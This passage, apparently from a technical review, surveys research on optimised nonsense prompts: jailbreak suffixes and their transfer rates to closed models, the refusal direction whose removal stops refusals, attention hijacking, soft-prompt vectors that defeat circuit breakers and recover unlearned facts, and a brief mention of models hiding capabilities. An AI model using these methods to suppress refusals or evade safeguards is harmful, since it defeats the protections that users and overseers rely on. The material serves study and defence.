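Many twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins from Vicuna to a range of models and had GPT-4 rate whether the responses answered the original prompts. Vicuna 7B itself got the top rating for 71 twins, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. These models are from 2024 or earlier. The test also didn't include shuffled versions of the original prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from surviving keywords. The result is encouraging for monitoring,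 because if strings work on many models, a second model can often work out the request behind them.

At least some of the garbled tokens in the twins affect the model's output. When Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word, the outputs generally changed more for twins than for the original prompts. They had expected the model to ignore many of the garbled tokens. The result fits the later finding that even fillers can't simply be removed from a nonsense prompt.

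### What seventeen models do with their twins

In their 2025 study of optimised prompts, Melamed and colleagues produced evil twins for 17 open models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. They used small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, because the search takes so much computing power. For each model, they started with 1,200 readable prompts and kept the 532 to 1,156 twins with a divergence of 10 or less.

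One token usually had far more influence than the rest. In models that had only been pretrained, it was most often a punctuation mark. For example, one prompt for Pythia 1.4B asked for a web address for a book recommendation website. In its scrambled twin, the most influential token was a cluster of punctuation at the end, followed by "URL". The readable prompts showed much the same pattern.

The two kinds of prompt differ more clearly in how often they use each token. In English, a few words such as "the" make up much of any text, and most words are rare. The twins, with their rarer tokens, spread their choices more evenly. Melamed and colleagues measured the evenness with normalised entropy:

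normalised entropy = −Σ_t p_t log p_t / log(number of different tokens)

Here p_t is the share of all tokens in the prompts that are token t. The result is 1 if every token occurs equally often, and lower if a few tokens dominate. For Pythia, it was 0.80 for the readable prompts and 0.93 for the twins. For the small model that Melamed and colleagues trained on children's stories, it was 0.71 and 0.90. One would expect an even spread from a search that doesn't favor common words.

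Melamed and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. At each layer, they recorded the activations at the last token of every prompt and ranked them by how much their averages differed between twins and readable prompts. A probe that used only the top-ranked activations could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy. Such probes might be able to warn a provider about optimised prompts before the model has finished processing them.

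It isn't clear what the probes detect. In the published examples, the readable prompts end in ordinary punctuation, whereas some of their scrambled twins end in clusters such as "?)", so a probe that reads the last position might partly be detecting those endings. In the baseline tests, probes did little better than chance at separating readable prompts from other readable prompts, as expected. But they did no better at separating readable prompts from randomly generated ones, even though random strings should be at least as easy to tell from English as twins are. A provider would want to understand the baseline result before relying on such a probe, and would also need to test the probe on prompts from other search methods, since every twin in the study came from variants of one method.

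The activations that identify twins might also make them work. Optimised prompts often break when someone changes a token, so Melamed and colleagues expected them to be similarly fragile inside the model. They set the top-ranked activations at one layer to zero and checked how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. This did more damage than zeroing random activations, but contrary to their hypothesis, in most layers it damaged the predictions for readable prompts about as much as those for twins. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, a summary of the group's work, concludes that the evidence doesn't support a simple set of dimensions dedicated to optimised prompts.

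In the last experiment, Melamed and colleagues turned each layer's vector at the last token into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the model's final one. They then measured how much these probabilities differed between each twin and its original. In models trained to follow instructions, the probabilities were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In models with only pretraining, they tended to differ more from the start but also converged at the end.

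The convergence was inevitable because the search had selected twins for similar outputs, but the experiment shows how late in the model it happens. The similarity in the early layers is harder to interpret, since those layers aren't meant to produce predictions and may give vague probabilities for any prompt.

### Is there a separate pathway for unnatural input?

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) suggested in *Unnatural language processing* that language models have accidentally developed a distinct pathway for processing unnatural input. Their evidence came from two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which had to complete facts such as the continent where a place lies. They compared handwritten prompts with optimised tokens and with learned vectors of the kind used in soft prompts.

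One handwritten prompt for the larger model was "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the place and Y the answer. An optimised version, "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", worked better. Across all tasks, this model was right 28.8% of the time with handwritten prompts, 46.1% with optimised tokens and 58.0% with learned vectors. The optimised tokens had an average perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the handwritten prompts.

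To compare what happened inside the models, Kervadec and colleagues recorded which units in the feed-forward layers each prompt activated. These layers process each position separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. For two prompts that activate the sets of units A and B,

overlap = (number of units in both A and B) / (number of units in A or B or both)

For instance, if two prompts each activate 100 units and share 30, their overlap is 30/170, or about 18%. Average overlaps ranged from 33% to 66% for prompts of the same kind and from 13% to 26% for prompts of different kinds. Simple classifiers using under 1% of the units could also tell any two kinds apart at every layer, even on tasks they had not seen in training.

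Kervadec and colleagues then looked for words that strongly activated the units typical of each kind of prompt. The units for handwritten prompts responded to ordinary words such as "noticed" and "really". In the smaller model, the units for optimised tokens often responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename", and the units for learned vectors responded mostly to symbols and code. But only four units in each model qualified as typical of optimised tokens, which is very little evidence for a pathway.

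The low overlaps are better supported, but they have other possible explanations. The three kinds of prompt produced the right answer at different rates, so some of the differences inside the model may reflect different outputs. Evil twins avoid most of this problem, because the search matches their outputs to the original prompt's. Kervadec and colleagues didn't compare English prompts with computer code or another natural language. If those overlapped with English just as little, the result would show only that different inputs activate different units. The overlap between handwritten and machine-made prompts tended to be higher in the larger of the two models, so the separation may shrink as models grow.

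All three researchers later worked on the study by Rakotonirina and colleagues, which suggests that models use shared processing for natural and optimised prompts. The same edits had similar effects on both kinds of prompt: the last token mattered most, and shuffling ruined them. Even in natural Wikipedia passages, the researchers could delete an average of 61% of the tokens without changing how Pythia 6.9B continued the text.

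Parts of the nonsense prompts also kept their individual meanings. One prompt containing "Phoenix" made the model write about the largest city in Arizona. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto", it wrote about the largest city in Canada. Among replacements that changed a single word of the output, the new token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one in 59% of cases. The original token was closer to the new output word in 48% of cases. The difference is modest, but it would be unexpected if each prompt worked only as an indivisible code.

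Kervadec and colleagues and the 17-model study both found that natural and unnatural prompts produce clearly different activations, and the study of twins shows that this happens even when the outputs nearly match. They differ on whether the unusual activations have a special function. The ablation, the most direct test so far, suggests that a model can represent a twin differently without relying on separate mechanisms to respond to it.

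This matters for safety training because a model might understand a scrambled harmful request but lack the internal signals that normally lead it to refuse. None of these experiments tested this, because they measured how models respond to harmless prompts.

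## Nonsense suffixes that suppress refusals

An adversarial suffix is a nonsense string optimised to stop a model from refusing the harmful request it is appended to. The request itself stays in plain English, so the model can easily understand it. In 2023 such suffixes worked on most of the chat models that researchers tested. Several newer models resist them far better. Experiments on small open models explain in some detail how these suffixes can suppress refusals.

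### What the 2023 search achieved

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search that *Talking Nonsense* later used to obtain chosen sentences. (This is Andy Zou, whereas the Zou of *Talking Nonsense* is James Zou.)

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that made the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. A model that begins this way usually goes on to give the answer. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target, because a request can be answered in many ways and a suffix made for one exact text would be useless for other requests. They also looked for a single suffix that worked on many requests. One found using 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna 7B, and another worked on 84% for Llama 2 7B.

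They then tried suffixes from open models on closed ones, using 388 harmful requests:

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column gives the attack's highest success rates because it counts a success if at least one suffix worked. PaLM 2's answers also varied, so the researchers checked eight per attempt and counted a success if any was harmful. Still, a single suffix made on small open models raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 47.4%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were so vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, part of the transfer reflects shared training data rather than a weakness of language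 models in general.

### How well suffixes transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Among the open models, the results were inconsistent. On average, suffixes made with the same source models as in 2023 did not increase harmful answers in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes made with Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. Even suffixes made with Llama 2 13B raised that model's own harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

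This is hard to reconcile with the 84% for Llama 2 7B, but the two teams measured different things. Zou and colleagues looked for typical refusal phrases, whereas Meade and colleagues had a guard model judge the answers. They also averaged over repeated searches, whose results varied widely. Two of three suffixes that they optimised on both sizes of Llama 2 produced no harmful answers from either model.

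Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling were all trained on judgements about which of two answers is better, whereas the more vulnerable models had mostly learned by imitating example answers. One model that imitated Llama 2's answers gave harmful responses to only 0.2% of plain requests, compared with Starling's 1.0%. But Meade and colleagues found models trained by imitation highly susceptible to suffixes, so a low rate of harmful responses to ordinary requests is weak evidence of how a model will respond to strange ones.

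Closed models were still vulnerable to gibberish suffixes in 2024. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) found GPT-4o about as vulnerable as GPT-4, though GPT-4o mini was more robust than GPT-3.5. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks models to find weaknesses, made suffixes on phi-3-medium and found that they did not work on phi-4.

*AnchorRep* (2026) ran the search directly on two open models. The suffixes succeeded on 5% of requests to Llama 3 8B and 77% of those to Mistral. The paper attributes Llama's low rate to Meta's safety training, which fits the pattern Meade and colleagues found.

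The closest evidence for GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested adding gibberish strings of optimised tokens to such instructions. Strings optimised on smaller open models did not transfer to GPT-5. On Qwen3 4B, gibberish worked in 24.1% of cases, compared with 45.2% for readable instructions that another language model had written and refined. Readable instructions refined against GPT-5 itself worked on it about 5% of the time.

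An agent that follows a hidden instruction to send an email has not necessarily overcome its safety training, so these results may not apply to refusals. The GPT-5 results for gibberish also measure only how well suffixes optimised on other models transfer to it. Optimising a suffix directly on GPT-5 requires a copy of the model, which only its developer has, so outsiders cannot tell how it would respond to one. Longer reasoning may help protect models like GPT-5, since *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that it improved defence against optimised input vectors.

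### How researchers found the refusal direction

To see why suffixes work, researchers needed a way to measure refusal inside a model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. At each layer and position, they subtracted one average from the other:

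r = average activation for harmful instructions − average activation for harmless instructions

This produced many candidate vectors per model. The researchers tried each on further instructions and kept the one that controlled refusals best while changing little else. The strength of this refusal direction in any activation x is then

strength = x · r / ‖r‖

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (2, 0), and the strength is the first number. A harmful request with the activation (2.8, 0.5) has a strength of 2.8, and the model refuses it.

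A difference between averages might accompany refusal without causing it, so Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of changing a model's activations. Removing the direction stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction hardly affected most other skills. Llama 3 70B scored 90.8% on GSM8K without it and 91.2% with it. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where scores fell consistently. A model can therefore stop refusing while keeping most of its other skills, as "mismatched generalization" predicts for strange input.

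The direction doesn't fully explain refusals, however. With it removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its standard safety instructions, but to only 22.6% with them. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "danger" rather than refusal itself.

### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues then took a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and appended it to 128 harmful requests. They also ran the same requests alone and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction was strong in both of those cases, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

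The random suffixes are just as far from natural text as the adversarial one, yet the model still produced its refusal signal when given them. Unfamiliar input alone is therefore not enough to make this model's safety training fail, so the suffix found by the search must have some more specific property.

The researchers examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. A head is one of several units within an attention step, each with its own set of weights on earlier positions. The eight heads normally concentrate on the request. With the adversarial suffix, much of their attention moved to the suffix, and they contributed less to the refusal direction. Random suffixes did not cause this shift.

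As with soft prompts, attention to the suffix leaves less for the rest of the input. The heads then pick up little of the harmful content, even though the full request is still there.

Arditi and colleagues point out that their analysis covers one suffix in one small model. Their result contrasts with earlier work they cite, in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if a model represents harm and the decision to refuse separately. In that case, a model under attack may still represent a request as harmful even as it answers, and a monitor could detect that representation.

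### Ten thousand suffixes per model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale. For each of four models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions and tried each suffix on the other 99 questions, which gave 990,000 suffix-question pairs per model.

For each pair, they calculated how far the suffix pushed the activation away from refusal and how far it shifted the activation in other directions. In the invented example, if a suffix moves the harmful request from (2.8, 0.5) to (0.9, 1.7), the push away from refusal is 2.8 − 0.9 = 1.9 and the sideways shift is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. They also measured how strongly each question activated the refusal direction without any suffix.

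A statistical model then estimated how each measure affects the odds that the suffix works. The table shows the factor by which the odds change when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages, calculated from the model's coefficients.

| Measure | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
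| Question's refusal strength without a suffix | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Sideways shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

Multiplying the odds of success by 21 would raise a 10% chance to 70%. The push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the question mattered more. In Llama 3.2, the question had no statistically significant effect. Together, the measures explained 69% of the variation in Qwen but only 19% in Llama 3.2, where suffixes rarely worked.

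The factors are large partly because Ball and colleagues measured activations at the end of the instruction, when the model is about to reply. If the model is about to comply, for whatever reason, the refusal direction should be weak there. The push is therefore more a sign of success than a cause of it. A more direct test gave weak support. Rewording a question so that it activated the refusal direction more made suffixes slightly less successful, with correlations of −0.18 in Llama 3.2 and −0.08 in Qwen.

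The suffixes seem to suppress refusals in general, largely regardless of the question's subject. If a suffix worked by adding something relevant to a particular question, it should transfer best to similar questions, but similarity between questions explained at most 4.8% of the variation in transfer. Some suffixes even failed on the question they were developed for and worked on others.

Suffixes found using Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. This may be because the search stops once a suffix works, and a more robust model requires a stronger suffix.

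### Taking over the last few tokens

Neither of these studies shows that the shift in attention makes a suffix work. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this by interfering with attention directly. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests. They had used only one request to find each suffix, but most suffixes also worked on more than 2% of the others, and the best worked on 20–60%.

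In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers blocked later tokens from attending to the suffix, one group at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the template tokens just before the reply, but attacks only occasionally failed when they blocked the reply's own tokens.

The suffix does more than make the model start its reply agreeably, even though the search rewarded only that opening. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an agreeable opening for the model and blocked the same connection again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed.

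They also tried the reverse on 300 requests, taking an attack that had failed and replacing its attention outputs at the template tokens with those from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. So the effect is shallow, in that it passes through a handful of tokens right before the answer. The stray space that broke Vicuna's refusals was in the same place.

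To measure how far a suffix takes over these tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output c at the last template token into the contributions of each part of the prompt. The dominance of a part with the contribution c_part is

dominance = (c_part · c) / ‖c‖²

If the request contributes (1, 1) and the suffix (3, −1), for example, the total is (4, 0). The request's dominance is 4/16 = 0.25 and the suffix's is 12/16 = 0.75. In the upper half of the model's layers, adversarial suffixes had more than one and a half times the dominance of other endings, which included random characters, formatting instructions and handwritten attempts to make the model comply. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly all of the attention output. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

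Hijacking was stronger for suffixes that worked on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 at one of the later layers. The trend persisted among attempts that the model had refused, so hijacking is not just a by-product of an attack succeeding. A provider might also use dominance as a warning sign, because they can calculate it before the model starts to respond.

Finally, they tried to damp the effect by taking the connections from the user's text to the template tokens and reducing the 1% with the most attention to a tenth of their strength. They did this for every prompt, harmful or not. This cut the success rate on a set of 1,500 attacks from 60% to 9% in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen 2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of usefulness fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

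This is a good trade-off, but the attacks all came from searches on the undamped models. A search that took the damping into account might find suffixes that spread their influence more widely. Damping also targets only attention hijacking. The handwritten attacks hijacked attention much less, so there is less reason to expect damping to stop them.

### Suffixes as features

A suffix could draw the model's attention by exploiting a numerical accident or through a feature the model has learned. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation, suggesting that suffixes may carry features, such as a style of answering, strong enough to override safety training. The idea comes from research on image recognition, where small changes that fool a system can be patterns it has learned to use.

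In their first experiment, they took harmless requests and had a model rewrite the answers as poems or numbered points. They then optimised suffixes, as tokens or as free vectors, to make a model answer in that style. They used no harmful text. The table shows how often each suffix produced the style on new harmless requests, and how often it led to harmful answers on 520 harmful requests.

| Suffix | Llama 2 7B: style | Llama 2 7B: harmful | Mistral 7B: style | Mistral 7B: harmful |
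|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 88.4% | 0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Poem, vectors | 96.4% | 3.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| Points, tokens | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Points, vectors | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The numbered-points suffixes suppressed refusals even though nothing in their training data rewarded harmful answers. The poem suffixes changed Llama 2's style but left its refusals almost intact, so a suffix can carry a strong feature without being adversarial. The results for Mistral are weaker evidence because it refuses less to begin with, as the experiment with the extra space showed.

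One possible reason that points defeat Llama 2's refusals and poems don't is that a numbered list fixes the first token of the answer, and refusals don't start with "1." The extra space had a similar effect on Vicuna, which began numbered lists and answered harmful requests. A poem leaves the opening free, and a model can presumably refuse in verse. If this explanation is right, the style matters less than whether it keeps the answer from starting as a refusal.

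Zhao and colleagues also compared the model's final vector for a request with a suffix to its final vectors for the request alone and the suffix alone. For the poem suffix, the combined vector resembled the request's (correlation 0.95) more than the suffix's (0.54). For the points suffix, the correlations were 0.47 with the request and 0.78 with the suffix. For suffixes from the 2023 search, they were 0.57 and 0.73. These correlations agree well with the attention study. When an attack works, the suffix shapes the state from which the model begins its reply more than the request does.

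The second experiment started with suffixes optimised on harmful requests and answers. When the researchers added them to harmless requests, some produced a recognisable style. One made a model give health tips as a BASIC program, and another made it repeat itself. These two styles appeared in 54–63% of answers to harmless requests, and both suffixes suppressed refusals about 90% of the time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues searched by hand for suffixes with a visible style and say that not all suffixes have one. A third suffix, which encouraged storytelling, produced stories for at most 29% of harmless requests but harmful answers for 93.5% of harmful ones, so storytelling can hardly be the reason it worked so often. The researchers suggest that the suffix may carry another feature that people don't recognise, but this hypothesis is hard to refute if any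 effect can count as a hidden feature.

In the third experiment, models were trained further on 1,000 harmless examples. GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to 0.5% of harmful requests if the examples were ordinary, 4.9% if they were poems and 72.7% if they were numbered points. The same style led to harmful answers whether it came from a suffix or from training, which supports the idea that the style itself weakens refusals. A company that adapts a model to its own harmless documents can therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and would need to test them again.

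### Can all three explanations be right?

The hijacking account is compatible with explanations based on meaning or quirks because it addresses a different question. It describes how a suffix works once it is in the prompt, but not why those particular tokens attract so much attention. Meaning and quirks are competing explanations for that.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence that the suffixes carry meaning. It found that the sparse-autoencoder features activated by suffixes from different source models had an average overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text. But all the suffixes are gibberish from the same kind of search, with the same kind of target, so they might share features that detect noise, like those that the "Be concise." soft prompt activated. Suffixes from the same search with a harmless target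 would be a better baseline than random text.

How poorly these suffixes transfer between models suggests that they exploit quirks of particular models rather than carry meaning. Models that played no part in the search could still read scrambled versions of harmless problems, as one would expect if the scrambled text carries meaning, but suffixes that suppress refusals often fail even on a larger model of the same family. Safety training may explain part of this difference, since it doesn't train models to refuse garbled maths problems. But Llama 2 7B and 13B had similar safety training, and each was vulnerable to some suffixes, so something in the suffixes must be specific to one model. It may be their effect on the refusal direction. Each model has its own refusal direction, so a string that pushes one model away from refusal need not do the same to another.

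"Mismatched generalization" explains why the weakness exists. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests, apparently without teaching it to keep attending to the request when other text distracts from it. If so, training on such distractions should help, and continuous adversarial training is one attempt to do this. Llama 3's robustness is suggestive, but Meta may have included suffixes in its safety training or may have trained the model more thoroughly. Outsiders can't tell which, so Llama 3 doesn't show whether models must see strange inputs in training to refuse them reliably.

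## Optimised input vectors as a test of what training removed

A search for an adversarial suffix can choose only among tokens. Someone with a copy of the model can instead optimise the input vectors directly, as prompt tuning does, to get answers that training was meant to prevent. This succeeds far more often, so it is a demanding test of whether training removed an ability or only hid it. However, success does not prove that the ability remained, because the right vectors can also make a model write text that it never learned.

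### What a search gains from using any vector

A vector search can follow the gradient in small steps and adjust every vector at once, while a token search has to jump from one token to another. A vector can also hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits. A single input vector in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A model can't use all those bits, but it can use far more than 17. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, took five strings of 150 random characters and, for each one, found a single vector that made a model write it. With 94 possible characters at each position, each string contains 150 × log₂(94), or about 983 bits. A prompt would need at least 58 tokens to specify that much.

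### Near-total success against refusals

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added optimised vectors to harmful requests written in plain English. As in the 2023 search for suffixes, they optimised only for an agreeable opening to the model's reply. They tested Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and two models with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. The vectors succeeded on every request to these five models and to the much larger Llama 3 70B. The text-based attacks they tried on the circuit-breaker models succeeded on at most 23% of requests to one and on none to the other. Those attacks took at least three and a half minutes per request on average, compared with just over a second for the vector search.

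Schwinn and colleagues then optimised one set of vectors on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. The vectors worked on 91.6% of the test requests for Llama 2 and on more than 96% for each of the circuit-breaker models. They can't have contained answers to requests that weren't used to optimise them, so the content must have come from the models. Replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens removed the effect, as it does with ordinary soft prompts.

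A separate model judged whether the answers were harmful, but nobody checked whether they were correct, so a confident but useless set of instructions would count as a success. Perplexity was lower under attack than without it, which suggests the text was fluent, but perplexity doesn't measure accuracy.

The result has limited implications for the security of open models, because anyone who can insert vectors can also retrain the model. In the same study, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 88.8% of requests after a short round of retraining. Optimising vectors took less computation and was slightly more effective. The vectors are more useful as a test, since they leave the model itself unchanged.

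### Why counting any success raises the figures

The 100% is a cumulative success rate. Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's answer 20 times during each search and counted the request as a success if any of the 20 answers was harmful. If every check had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n checks would be

cumulative success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 10% and 20 checks, this gives 88%. The increase is usually smaller in practice because real checks are not independent. They come from successive stages of one search, and some requests are harder than others.

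An earlier version of the paper by Schwinn and colleagues reports success both at any point in the search and at its end, counting a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrases. One set of vectors for Vicuna succeeded at some point on 97.7% of requests, but its final form succeeded on 71.2%. For Llama 2, on requests not used in the search, the two figures were as far apart as 99.0% and 66.9%. Later stages of a search often did worse than earlier ones, so the last attempt isn't a neutral measure either.

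Schwinn and colleagues argue that a model should not reveal sensitive information even once in many attempts. That standard is reasonable if the person asking can recognise the right answer. Someone who gets 20 different names in reply to a question, and cannot check them, has learned much less than the cumulative rate implies.

### Facts that a model was trained to forget

The distinction matters more for the version of Llama 2 that its developers trained to forget Harry Potter. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions with short answers and again optimised the vectors only to produce an opening that didn't contain the answer, such as one confirming that Harry has two best friends. The model named the friends as Sarah and Tom without the vectors, and as Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger with them.

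| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, one attempt | 34.5% |
| Forgetful model, one attempt | 3.6% |
| Forgetful model, any of 100 random samples, no vectors | 27.8% |
| Forgetful model, optimised vectors, any success | 25.5% |
| The same, also counting words read from earlier layers | 30.9% |
| Optimised vectors and random sampling together | 38.2% |

The model trained to forget scored 30.9% over many attempts, while the original scored 34.5% with only one and would surely also do better with more tries. The small gap therefore doesn't show that the model had forgotten almost nothing. Plain sampling, with no strange input, did slightly better than the vectors when only the model's final output counted. The vectors needed fewer tries, though. When the model had produced the agreeable opening, an average attempt was right 9.7% of the time, compared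 with 3.6% for a random sample.

So the knowledge was still in the model, and fairly ordinary methods could reach it. One vector shared by all the questions worked better than a separate vector for each, which is the best evidence that the vectors didn't supply the answers. A shared vector optimised on a quarter of the questions also drew out 28.6% of the answers to the rest.

Schwinn and colleagues found a similar effect on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is trained on facts about invented writers and then made to forget some of them. Overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.28 or less to at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase is harder to interpret, because an answer in the right form shares many ordinary words with the correct one even if its facts are wrong. A model never trained on facts about the writers would be a useful comparison.

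### Success on a model that never knew the answer

Chen and colleagues made that comparison with a different kind of search. They appended vectors to questions, optimised them to produce the full correct answer, and counted how many vectors each answer needed. If the forgetting methods had worked, the models should have needed more vectors afterwards. On TOFU, Llama 2 needed an average of 3.0 vectors after training on the writers, and 3.1 to 3.4 after any of seven forgetting methods was applied. The original Llama 2, which had not been trained on the writers, needed 3.1. Results for Llama 3 were similar.

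None of the differences was statistically significant, though the counts varied so much between questions that the comparison could have missed a small effect. Even if it did, the test can't show that a model failed to forget the invented facts, because it also found them in the original model, which never learned them. Forced sentences have the same problem, but it is worse with vectors because they can hold more of the answer than tokens can.

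Chen and colleagues make this criticism of vector attacks on unlearning in general, including the work of Schwinn and colleagues. The criticism applies fully only when the search is given the answer. The Harry Potter vectors were optimised towards openings that didn't contain answers, and one shared vector worked on new questions. A forced answer can't explain either result.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied the same safeguard in a larger test, requiring each attack to use one change for all questions. It tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, trained by eight methods to forget biology that could be misused. In the best version from each method, training had lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 70% to between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The best text-based attacks raised it to at most 39%. The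 best attacks on the model's internals raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. For the eighth, they raised it only to 36%, but that model had lost much of its ability to write fluently.

Retraining was the most effective of these attacks, so the high figures are little evidence of what vectors can do alone. However, models more vulnerable to changes in their embeddings also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. A developer could therefore use a quick vector search to estimate how well a model will resist text attacks that nobody has tried yet. This correlation is across whole models, so it doesn't show that a text attack could also recover a particular fact recovered with vectors.

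Changing a model's internal activations gives similar evidence. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, reports that removing certain directions from one model's activations brought its biology score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning. Removing them didn't change the model's weights, so the training had evidently blocked the knowledge without erasing it.

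### Measuring how close a capability is

The number of vectors can also serve as a measure of how accessible a skill is. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, defines the distance from a model to a behaviour as

distance = the smallest n for which n optimised vectors bring the model's error below a chosen threshold

If a single optimised input vector can bring out a skill, the skill is easy to elicit, but if hundreds of vectors still don't produce it, the model may not have it.

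Nordby tried this on small open models. With one vector, a 410-million-parameter model trying to repeat a single token gave the right token a typical probability of 85%. For a nine-token phrase, the typical probability was 6% with one vector, and it took 64 vectors to bring it close to 100%. Chess was much harder: a 70-million-parameter model kept improving up to about 512 vectors, but even then it struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the model probably had no real chess skill, only fragments that the vectors could combine to imitate the format.

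Another experiment tried to undo chat training, which had made the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. Giving the chat model and its pretrained original 64 optimised input vectors each shrank the gap between them by nearly two thirds. In sample conversations, the vectors also made the chat model more likely to follow questionable instructions, although they had been optimised only to predict web text. This fits the view that chat training is a fairly superficial change to the pretrained model.

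A high vector count can result from a long phrase or a poor search, even if the skill itself is not hard to elicit. In the repetition test, the vectors had to specify the phrase as well as the act of repeating it, so a longer phrase needs more vectors even if repetition is easy. Nordby also stopped most searches early for lack of computing power, and 64 vectors sometimes did worse than 16.

The measure would be most useful for testing a model that deliberately hides what it can do. Nordby argues that such a model could fool people who ask it questions but not an optimiser that follows gradients through its internal workings. That seems plausible, but Nordby did not test such a model and concedes that the search might fail on one.

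### The same words with a different input

Altered vectors can also make a model safer. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, start from the embeddings X of a user's prompt and make several copies with small random changes U_1 to U_N. The model answers each copy, and OpenAI's moderation tool scores each answer for harm, from 0 to 1. If h(X) is the score of the answer to X, the estimated direction of increasing harm is

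g = (1/N) Σ_i [ (h(X + μU_i) − h(X)) / μ ] · U_i

where μ sets the size of the random changes. The method moves X a fixed distance against g and repeats this until the score falls below 0.1.

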